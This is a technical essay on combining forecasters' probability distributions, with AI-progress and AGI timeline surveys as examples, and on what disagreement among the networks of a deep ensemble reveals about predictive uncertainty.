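Campbell and Moore looked for overprecision in 16,559 forecasts from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, going back to 1968. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that the forecasters were on average 53% confident of being right but were right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right two thirds of the time. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), a summary in the Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, reports that Campbell and Moore found little optimistic bias, so wishful thinking doesn't explain the forecasters' overconfidence.

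The survey collects probabilities for bins, so a forecast presumably counted as right if the outcome fell in the forecaster's most likely bin. In a normal distribution, 53% of the probability lies within 0.72 standard deviations of the mean, and 23% lies within 0.29. If the most likely bin was centred on the forecaster's mean, this suggests that actual errors were roughly 2.5 times as large as the distributions implied. With errors that large, an 80% range contains the outcome about 40% of the time, and a 90% range about half the time.

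Other people's 90% ranges do about as badly. According to an essay written with the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, they usually contain the true value 40% to 60% of the time, and the reason may be that people trade accuracy for informativeness. For example, a range of 1 million to 1 billion for the United Kingdom's population is certainly correct but not very informative, so people give a narrower range that is more useful and more often wrong. If this is right, a stated range is partly an attempt to be helpful, and anyone who treats it as the forecaster's full distribution will get tails that are too thin.

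The problem is worse for distant forecasts. In an analysis published on Liberty Street Economics and reported in Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), the economist Marco Del Negro compared the survey's stated uncertainty with its errors from 1982 to 2022. He found that the two matched on average for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones. Zarnowitz and Lambros's inflation figures from the 1970s showed much the same pattern. Forecasts about AI often look ten or twenty-five years ahead.

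Changing the form of the question may reduce overprecision a little. Hu and Simmons (2019), who re-examine the idea, cite research by Haran and colleagues in which people gave wider ranges, and were right more often, when they had to spread probability over all the possible outcomes. But the economists in Campbell and Moore's data were already doing that and were still overprecise.

### How AI forecasts have fared

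The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked about near-term AI progress as well as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved, and gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
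|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are the probabilities of progress at least as fast as what occurred, they should average about 50% for calibrated forecasters. They averaged 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. A probability below 10% also means that the result fell outside the group's 80% range, which happened on three of the four questions for superforecasters and on one for experts. One miss is not a very bad result for the experts. But the four questions are not really separate tests, because all the results depended on how quickly language models improved, and a forecaster who misjudged that would miss on every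 question.

Although the participants underestimated some changes, they were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50.

An earlier contest had a similar result for AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had professional forecasters predict benchmark scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that the score on MATH was 50.3%, in the far tail of their distributions. Forecasts in the follow-up were also too low, but accounts differ on who did worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year and superforecasters had not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress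 even more than the forecasters did.

In late 2025, the median expert on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, so one problem changes the score by almost seven points. In the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters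 Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. On five benchmarks for the end of 2025, their medians were almost exact on two, 7 points too high on one, and 13 and 20 points too low on the others. Even this group underestimated AI companies' revenue, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

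Most of these comparisons use medians, and a median that proves too low is not in itself a sign of overprecision, because half of a calibrated forecaster's medians should be too low. A test of ranges has to count how often the outcome falls inside them. Todd, who sits on the expert panel, did this for five personal forecasts in October 2026. Three outcomes fell inside the ranges, and the other two forecasts were far too slow. One of those two predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI had scored 94% by September. Five forecasts are a small sample, and two of the three successes were predictions for the end of 2026, which could still fail.

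In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it was no more accurate than extending the current trend.

### Three rules

Write Fᵢ(x) for the probability that forecaster i gives to an outcome of x or less, and Qᵢ(p) for the same forecaster's quantile, the value with probability p below it. The density fᵢ(x) is the height of the forecaster's curve at x. With n forecasters and equal weights, the rules are:

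- linear pool: F(x) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(x)
- quantile averaging: Q(p) = (1/n) Σ Qᵢ(p)
- logarithmic pool: f(x) = c × [f₁(x) × f₂(x) × … × fₙ(x)]^(1/n)

The linear pool takes a value, such as the year 2040, and averages the probabilities that forecasters give it. Quantile averaging takes a probability, such as 90%, and averages the years at which forecasters' distributions reach it. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the curves' heights and rescales it by the constant c so that the total probability is 1. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

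Suppose two forecasters give normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 4. The first forecaster puts the chance of an outcome above 5 at 1 in 3.5 million, and the second puts it at 15.9%. The linear pool averages these probabilities, which gives 7.9%.

For quantile averaging, let z be the p quantile of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two forecasters' p quantiles are z and 4 + z, which average to 2 + z. The combined distribution is therefore normal with mean 2, and its standard deviation is still 1. Since 5 is three standard deviations above the mean, the chance of an outcome above 5 is only 0.13%.

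The logarithmic pool gives the same answer here. The two curves are proportional to exp(−x²/2) and exp(−(x − 4)²/2), and the square root of their product is proportional to exp(−(x − 2)²/2). This is a normal curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1.

Both rules give an outcome above 5 about a sixtieth of the probability that the linear pool gives it. They also put 68% of the probability between 1 and 3, a range that both forecasters thought unlikely, at 16% each.

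The two rules give different results when one forecaster is less sure than the other. The right-hand column shows the results when the forecast centred on 4 has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1.

| Chance of an outcome above 5 | Standard deviations 1 and 1 | Standard deviations 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 7.9% | 18.5% |
| Quantile averaging | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.13% | 0.03% |

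For normal distributions, quantile averaging averages the standard deviations, giving 2. The logarithmic pool instead averages the reciprocals of the variances, 1 and 1/9, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3 and moves the centre down to 0.4, close to the more confident forecaster's. The logarithmic pool has made extreme outcomes less likely even though the second forecaster now considers them more likely.

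This is reasonable if narrow curves come from better information, but among overprecise forecasters, the narrowest curve may belong to the most overconfident person. The logarithmic pool does have one advantage over the linear pool, since new evidence can be applied before or after pooling with the same result. If everyone multiplies their curve by the same factor, the geometric mean changes by that factor too.

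### Dates are harder than bell curves

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tried several of these rules on the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Quantile averaging failed because a few people gave enormous numbers. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000. The geometric mean of odds failed because, in almost any year, some respondents' fitted curves were so close to 0% or 100% that they alone determined the result.

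That left the linear pool, which Grace and colleagues had used, and the median. Taking the median probability for each year gives the same distribution as taking the median year for each probability. Adamczewski chose the median partly for this convenience, and expressed very low confidence that it was an improvement. The median always produced a narrower distribution than the linear pool. It also doesn't show how split the researchers were. Many thought it nearly certain that all occupations would be automated by 2080 and by 2100, and many thought it nearly impossible.

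The choice of pooling method can move published dates by years. The linear pool gave a 20% chance that machines could do every task by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. Adamczewski's version moves those dates to 2048 and 2103, although part of the change comes from merging the question about tasks with the one about occupations.

### Is the linear pool too wide?

The main objection to the linear pool is Ranjan and Gneiting's 2010 proof that averaging calibrated but different probabilities for yes-or-no events produces probabilities that are too cautious, and so not calibrated. Krüger proves a counterpart for full distributions, in which the excess caution depends on how much the forecasters disagree.

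Variances show why. Let V be the average individual variance and D the disagreement between the means. If the forecasters are calibrated, their squared errors average V over many forecasts. By the identity that Lahiri and colleagues use, this equals the squared error of the average forecast plus D. Averaged over many forecasts, then:

- squared error of the average forecast = V − D
- variance of the linear pool = V + D

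The pool's variance is too large by 2D. Calibrated forecasters who disagree have different information, and averaging their forecasts combines some of it.

Suppose a company's profit is the sum of the profits of two divisions, which vary independently around zero, each with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster has seen the first division's accounts and another has seen the second's. Each gives a calibrated forecast of the total with a variance of 1, and the variance between their best guesses averages 0.5. The linear pool's variance therefore averages 1.5, while the mean squared error of the average forecast is only 0.5. Quantile averaging gives a variance of 1, which is closer but still too large. If both divisions made a profit of 1, the forecasters agree on a total of 1, but the actual total is 2.

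Because V − D cannot be negative, calibrated forecasters cannot routinely disagree by more than their own stated variance. In the example with centres at 0 and 4, V is 1 and D is 4. That could happen once by bad luck, but if it happens often, some forecasters' ranges are too narrow. The ranges given by the AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey may also be too narrow. Differences between the experts made up 62% of their total variance for labour force participation in 2050, although one question is not enough to be sure.

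The objection is much weaker if the forecasters are overprecise. Suppose their stated variances average 1 but their squared errors average 6, about what the rough estimate from Campbell and Moore's figures implies. If disagreement is 2.5, the pool's variance and the squared error of the average forecast are both 3.5, so the pool's extra width exactly offsets the overprecision. If disagreement is only 0.1, as it might be among forecasters who read the same reports, the pool's variance is 1.1 and the squared error is 5.9. The linear pool's extra width therefore makes up for overprecision only when forecasters disagree a lot.

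In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compared the linear pool, which averages probabilities, with quantile averaging. They showed that both give the same mean but quantile averaging always gives the smaller variance. On growth and inflation forecasts from the American survey, quantile averaging performed better even where the linear pool was already too narrow, so its advantage cannot have come only from removing excess width. They also point to its shape, which stays roughly like that of the individual curves, whereas the pool can have several humps or a long tail.

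Krüger's results favour the linear pool on other grounds. For the family of measures described earlier, the pool best represents the group because it is the distribution closest on average to the individual ones. Its score is also better than the forecasters' average score by exactly the amount of their disagreement, whatever the outcome. Quantile averaging can be better calibrated than the pool, but both fail the strictest test, which requires outcomes to follow a given distribution across all the occasions when that distribution is forecast.

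### Noise or real uncertainty

Forecasters could choose between the rules based on past accuracy if they had a long enough record, but epidemic modellers often have none. Public-health agencies ask several teams to project an outbreak under assumed conditions, such as a vaccination campaign, and if the campaign never takes place, nobody can check the projections. For such cases, Howerton and colleagues argue in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (2023) that the choice should follow from a hypothesis about why the models differ. The linear pool keeps the differences, treating them as real uncertainty, while quantile averaging, which they call the Vincent average, treats them as something like sampling error and averages them away.

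Suppose one team assumes immunity lasts for years and another assumes it fades within months. Averaging their quantiles gives a forecast of an epidemic that follows from neither assumption, while the linear pool keeps both teams' scenarios as possibilities.

We can use the stated widths to partly check whether a difference between forecasters is only noise. If two forecasters' errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, their centres will be 4 or more apart in only about one in 200 cases. A gap that large suggests that the forecasters disagree about something substantial or are overprecise. In both cases, quantile averaging gives a range that is too narrow.

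The choice between the linear pool and quantile averaging barely matters when forecasters' centres are close together. In the first group of five from the start of this report, with centres from 2031 to 2035 and standard deviations of 6 years, the linear pool gives a 2.6% chance of arrival after 2045 and quantile averaging gives 2.3%. In the second group, with centres from 2030 to 2070 and standard deviations of 3 years, the linear pool gives a 20% chance of arrival after 2065, but quantile averaging gives about 1 in 3.5 million, even though one of the five forecasters expects 2070.

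Many AI forecasts, like the epidemic projections, are conditional on scenarios that may not happen. Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for AI progress, at most one of which will match events, so most of the economists' conditional forecasts will never be tested. The economists also disagree partly because of noise and partly because they hold rival theories. Where their written reasons show who holds which theory, an analyst could average quantiles among people who share one, then combine the resulting distributions in a linear pool.

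### Extremizing

For yes-or-no questions, forecasting teams often push the average probability further from 50%, a practice called extremizing. Suppose an event has even odds before anyone investigates. Two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Each multiplies the odds by 3 and says 75%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 9 and say 90%, but any average of 75% and 75% is 75%.

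To extremize, one raises the odds of the average to a power a greater than 1. If p is the average probability, the new probability is

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

In the example, a = 2 turns 75% into 90%. If n forecasters all hold separate evidence, a should be n. If they all hold the same evidence, a should be 1, because a higher power would count that evidence more than once. So if ten forecasters each say 75%, the combined forecast could be anywhere from 75% to 99.998%. The right value of a depends on how much their information overlaps, which can't be determined from their probabilities alone. Analysts usually choose a based on what worked on past questions.

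In 2014, Baron and colleagues gave a further reason for extremizing. A probability near 0% or 100% has more room to err towards 50% than away from it, so random errors pull the arithmetic mean towards 50%. Taking the median avoids this but doesn't restore the information that each forecaster lacked.

The formula also assumes that everyone started from even odds. Suppose instead that the probability starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and each of the two forecasters finds evidence that triples those odds, giving 13.6%. Together their evidence supports odds of 9 to 19, or 32%. But extremizing 13.6% with a power of 2 lowers it to 2.4%, which is below the starting 5% even though both forecasters found evidence for the event. The correct adjustment moves away from the starting probability, but people may not agree on what that was for rare or unprecedented events.

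Estimates of AI risk are poor candidates for extremizing because the forecasters have mostly the same evidence. The tournament's participants spent months exchanging arguments, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters based their November revision largely on the same estimate from METR. Extremizing would also magnify any error they share. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the mathematics result that it achieved in July 2025, and extremizing with a power of 2 would have cut that to 0.06%.

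### Choosing a rule and asking for what it needs

A planner who needs the probability of an extreme outcome but can't tell which of several theories is right should use the linear pool, because it gives that outcome at least 1/n of the probability that any of the n forecasters gives it. Quantile averaging is better when the forecasters are making noisy estimates of the same thing, their ranges overlap a great deal, and past errors show that those ranges are wide enough. The logarithmic pool requires more trust in the forecasters, because one very confident person can dominate it. Analysts need questions that have already resolved to estimate how much to extremize.

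Equal weights are a reasonable default. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk, so giving the more accurate forecasters extra weight would have done little to resolve the disagreement about extinction.

None of these rules works on best guesses alone. For a quantity or a date, each person has to give at least three points, including at least one in the tail that matters. A fitted curve is a poor replacement for asking about the tail. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, while the gamma curve fitted to that person's answers gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of a later date from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

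Surveys also need to ask the question in more than one form. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task within 20 years when the question asked for dates, but within 40 years when it asked for probabilities.

If an event may never happen, the survey should ask for the chance that it happens, and then for dates assuming it does. The expert panel did this in spring 2026 for AGI, defined roughly as AI that outperforms strong human professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. The institute's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast, but that date assumes the panellists agree before 2100. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050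 is only about 40% (80% × 50%), and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

Most of the panel's published summaries give the median of each answer in this way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, the median expert gives a 25% chance that a major government will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Like the institute's published ranges for the economists, these dates leave out disagreement among the experts. Other researchers need each person's answers to calculate a linear pool or to choose a different rule later.

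## What does disagreement within a deep ensemble measure?

Survey organizers are limited to the forecasters they can find, but engineers can train as many neural networks as their computing power allows. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. Another run from different random weights produces a slightly different network, and engineers often use the spread between the predictions of several such networks as the uncertainty of the prediction. Because they can check thousands of predictions against known answers, they have tested spread as a substitute for uncertainty far more thoroughly than economists could.

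### The recipe

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) set out the method that most later work uses or criticises. The networks in a deep ensemble have the same design and train on the whole dataset, differing only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. The paper recommends using five networks.

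In regression, where the answer is a number, each network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for an input x. For an example with the true answer y, training tries to make this penalty small:

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x)

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a bad guess but adds a penalty on every example. A network therefore scores best when its variance matches its typical squared error on similar inputs. The ensemble's forecast is the linear pool of the networks' normal curves. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace this pool with a single normal curve that has the same mean and variance.

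Many engineers trained networks to output only a best guess and used the spread of the guesses as the variance. This shortcut leaves out half the method, the variance that each network learns to predict. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried the shortcut with five networks that predicted the year a song came out. The resulting 80% ranges contained the true year only 20% of the time. In a normal distribution, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean and 20% lies within 0.25, so the errors were roughly five times as large as the spread implied. The ranges were well calibrated when the networks also learned a variance.

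The table shows the average penalty on new data for four other datasets, up to a constant. Lower is better.

| | Five networks, spread only | Ten networks, spread only | One network with a variance | Five networks with variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Strength of concrete | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Power plant output | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
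| Naval propulsion plant | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 |

On the first three datasets, a single network that estimated its own variance did far better than ten that didn't, although the best guesses were about equally accurate. The naval data are an exception because the best guesses were almost exact, so ignoring the networks' own variances did not worsen the results.

In classification, each network assigns a probability to every class, and the ensemble averages these probabilities. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, averaging five networks cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, and averaging ten cut it to 18.7%. Averaging also made predictions less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The more networks they averaged, the more evenly the probabilities were spread over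 the ten digits. Results like these made deep ensembles the default way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty.

### Aleatoric and epistemic parts

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain. Machine-learning researchers usually use the law of total variance to split an ensemble's variance into these two parts. They call the average of the variances the networks predict aleatoric, and the variance of the means they predict epistemic.

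Suppose three networks predict that a building will use 98, 100 and 102 units of energy tomorrow, each with a standard deviation of 6. The aleatoric variance is 36, the epistemic variance is 2.7 and the total is 38.7. The ensemble's standard deviation is therefore 6.2, but someone who sees only the three guesses would calculate 1.6.

For classification, researchers mostly use entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

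H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

It is measured in bits. It is zero if one class has all the probability, and for two classes it reaches its maximum of one bit at 50% each. The split, which Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, give alongside the one for regression, is

entropy of the average = average entropy + mutual information

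Mutual information, the disagreement term, measures how much learning which network was picked at random would reduce uncertainty about the answer, on average. In each of the three cases below, two networks give the probability that a photograph shows a cat.

| Probabilities of "cat" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
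| 10% and 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 97% and 97% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

Forecasts of 50% and 50% have the same average as 10% and 90%, so the two pairs are equivalent for a single bet. The difference matters to an engineer who can pay people to label a few more photographs. If both networks give 50%, the photograph may be too blurry for anyone to tell, but if they give 10% and 90%, a label will show that one of them has learned something wrong. If both networks give 97% and the animal is a fox, nothing in the table shows the mistake.

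These formulas do not reliably separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A network may give 50% because the photograph is blurry or because it never learned to distinguish cats from foxes, and the formula counts both as aleatoric. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) describes the same problem in regression. Suppose the true noise has a variance of 1, but every network's guess for a certain kind of input is 3 too low. The networks hardly disagree, and because their squared errors in training average 1 + 3² = 10, they learn a variance of about 10. The total uncertainty is about right, but nearly all of it is counted as aleatoric, so an engineer would conclude that more data would not help, when better training could remove nine tenths of it. The paper demonstrates this with almost noiseless data from a curve that wiggles too fast for the networks to follow. The ensemble's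 errors were still counted as noise, and it showed little epistemic uncertainty.

On unfamiliar inputs even the total can be too small, because a network learns its variance from errors on the training examples.

The June 2026 paper *Can we trust our models?* accepts part of this criticism. It proves that if a model's epistemic estimate is calibrated in the paper's sense, its spread cannot include bias. But it argues that such a model can be trusted locally, even if no estimate captures all epistemic uncertainty everywhere. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that epistemic estimates are fit for high-stakes decisions only if AI developers acknowledge their limitations and users fully understand them.

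### Why the networks make the same mistakes

Networks in an ensemble learn from the same examples, so a wrong label or a missing kind of example affects all of them. If every boat in the training photographs is on water, they may all learn to recognise water and then misjudge a boat in a garage. The networks also share an architecture, which makes some patterns easier to learn than others, and a training method, which tends to produce similar solutions among the many that fit the data.

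Each network's error has a common part and a private part, like the forecaster's error described earlier. If each error has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between any two networks' errors is the common part's share of the variance. The table shows what this implies for ten networks. Its last column assumes the errors are normally distributed.

| Correlation of errors | Spread | Typical error of the average | How often a 95% range based on the spread contains the truth |
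|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 | Almost always |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 94% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 35% |

With a correlation of 0.8, the average's error is twice the spread, and using a hundred networks would reduce that error only from 0.91 to 0.90. Random noise in the outcome also raises the correlation, because every network is compared with the same outcome. This is probably much of why the spread did so badly on the songs, since a song's sound only roughly indicates its year.

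The networks in an ensemble can be very alike. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. Nine had average errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, and one badly trained network had an error of 6.69%. The ensemble was accurate, with an average error of 2.89%, but its uncertainty bands were severely overconfident. The researchers deliberately kept the bad network because they regard its disagreement with the others as part of the signal. That is debatable, since a failed training run widens the spread without showing that an input is hard to predict, and the bands were too narrow even with that network included. The test set contained only five simulations.

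Vieira and colleagues ran a broader test on networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road maps. In these networks, each point repeatedly combines its information with its neighbours'. Across eight datasets, separately trained networks converged to nearly the same predictions. In earlier image benchmarks, an ensemble typically gave the correct answers about 20% more probability than a single network. On graphs, the gain was below 1% for classification and usually about 5% for regression, and most of it came from more accurate best guesses. Ensembles of ten networks did no better than ensembles of five. Vieira and colleagues attribute the similar predictions partly to averaging over neighbours, which smooths away differences between the networks.

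The worst case was a dataset of traffic speeds. The ensemble's guesses had a typical error of 13.6, against 16.4 for a trivial forecast that gave every road the same normal curve. But the ensemble's ranges were so narrow that its penalty was worse, 2.39 against the trivial forecast's 1.37. A Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured roads, had a penalty of 0.98.

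A deep ensemble has no such built-in measure of distance. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that the ensemble never compares a new input with the training data. Its spread grows on unfamiliar inputs only if the networks' predictions happen to diverge there.

### What the spread responds to

The networks in a deep ensemble differ only because of randomness in training, so their spread measures only the effects of that randomness. Researchers disagree about how good a substitute this spread is for epistemic uncertainty.

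*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defends using disagreement within a deep ensemble to measure epistemic uncertainty. It compares deep ensembles with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new dataset from the original and trains a network on each. The resulting networks differ because of both the choice of examples and the randomness of training. Training randomness appeared to account for most of this variation, so a deep ensemble, which captures only the effect of training randomness, would still capture most of it. The comparison leaves out any error that every retrained network would make, because a shared error doesn't make the networks differ.

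*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) is much more critical. It proves that when training completely determines the network's predictions, disagreement falls below the true epistemic uncertainty. When training leaves some predictions undetermined, the disagreement there comes from the random starting weights, and its size depends on their scale, which engineers choose to make training work well. In the paper's linear example, the ensemble misstates the epistemic variance by a factor of (α/τ)², where α is the scale of the starting weights and τ is the scale that one's actual beliefs would justify. Doubling α therefore doubles the ensemble's apparent uncertainty, measured by its standard deviation, even though the data are unchanged.

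Disagreement, measured as the variance of the networks' probabilities, equals the amount by which the ensemble's forecast improves on the networks' average Brier score. The Brier score is the squared distance between a forecast's probabilities and the outcome, summed over the classes, so lower scores are better. If two networks give "cat" 10% and 90% and the animal is a cat, they score 1.62 and 0.02, which average 0.82. The ensemble's forecast of 50% scores 0.50. The improvement, 0.32, equals the variance summed over the two classes, and would be the same if the animal were not a cat. An engineer can therefore calculate the improvement before knowing the outcome, but the variance doesn't measure the ensemble's remaining error, which is 0.50 here. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) uses this measure of disagreement in ensembles that forecast El Niño.

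### A larger network instead

If disagreement measures what averaging gains, does an ensemble contain any information that a single better network would lack? Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* using two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five networks, and measured disagreement on familiar images and on images from different sources.

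The networks disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, as most researchers expected, but the individual networks were also less sure of those images. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, the difference in disagreement was either only a few percentage points or not significant. In these tests, disagreement added almost nothing to the average single network's uncertainty as a way to detect unfamiliar images.

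They then compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of about the same accuracy. For each image, they calculated how much each improved on a single small network. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones, about as high as the correlation between the improvements of two ensembles. The inputs on which small networks disagree are therefore largely the ones on which a larger network would do better. Ensembles were also no more robust than single networks, since their accuracy on unfamiliar images was about what their accuracy on familiar ones would predict.

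*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It shows that an infinite ensemble of simplified models, with random features and more parameters than training examples, makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve predictions, since training one large network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. But they object to treating disagreement among an ensemble's members as a separate source of information about uncertainty.

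### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) first grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, in arrangements ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve, and averaged the predictions within each group. The larger the groups, the less their averages disagreed. This follows from the standard error, since the average of twelve networks varies much less than a single network does. Disagreement between larger groups was also slightly worse at detecting photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training data.

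Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a large network, whose layers combine the outputs of many units. A wide network may therefore act like a group of smaller ones, and several wide networks will disagree less. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and compared how much they disagreed on digits and on pictures of clothes. The detection score is the chance that a random picture of clothes causes more disagreement than a random digit.

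| Width of the networks | Extra disagreement on clothes | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 0.144 | 0.842 |
| 128 | 0.100 | 0.848 |

With wider networks, the extra disagreement fell by almost half, yet detection improved slightly. Disagreement still ranked the pictures usefully, but its size was not comparable across widths, so an alarm set at a fixed level of disagreement would go off less often after a switch to wider networks. Total entropy was a slightly better detector than disagreement at every width tested, so separating out the epistemic part did not help.

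Kirsch recovered much of the lost disagreement by extracting ten sub-networks from one wide network. This is consistent with hidden averaging but doesn't prove it. The sub-networks were also worse than the original network at detecting clothes.

Disagreement also might not vanish as networks become infinitely wide. Kirsch cites a theory of infinitely wide networks as implying that every random start leads to the same function. But *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) uses the same theory, and its formulas still contain a spread left over from the starting weights.

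### When networks share their training targets

Ghasemipour and colleagues studied ensembles in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed record of past behaviour which actions earn the most reward. It can't try an action to see what happens, so it needs to be cautious about actions that are rare in the record. A common method trains several networks to estimate the total reward that will follow each action, then uses the mean of their estimates minus the standard deviation.

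The networks learn from a target for each action, which is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next step. Many systems calculated one cautious target from the whole ensemble and trained every network towards it. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that sharing a target in this way can turn the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus.

The reason is that networks generalise, so changing one estimate also changes others, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose the value of action A depends on its own estimate with a weight of 1 and on action B's estimate with a weight of −0.5, and the networks' independent errors have standard deviations of 1 for A and 4 for B. With shared targets, the penalties are calculated first and then combined, which gives 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. Subtracting this negative penalty raises A's value because B is uncertain. If each network learns from its own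 targets, the errors are combined first, and their standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. A standard deviation can't be negative, so subtracting it never raises A's value.

In 1,000 random simulations of a simple problem, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one action in 221, after the researchers filtered out runs in which learning could have diverged. In tests where a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze, shared targets completely failed, whether the ensemble had 4 networks or 64. Switching to separate targets meant changing two lines of code. With 64 networks, separate targets scored 72.6 on one of the largest mazes, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The choice mattered less on easier walking tasks, where one version of shared targets did as well as separate ones with four networks.

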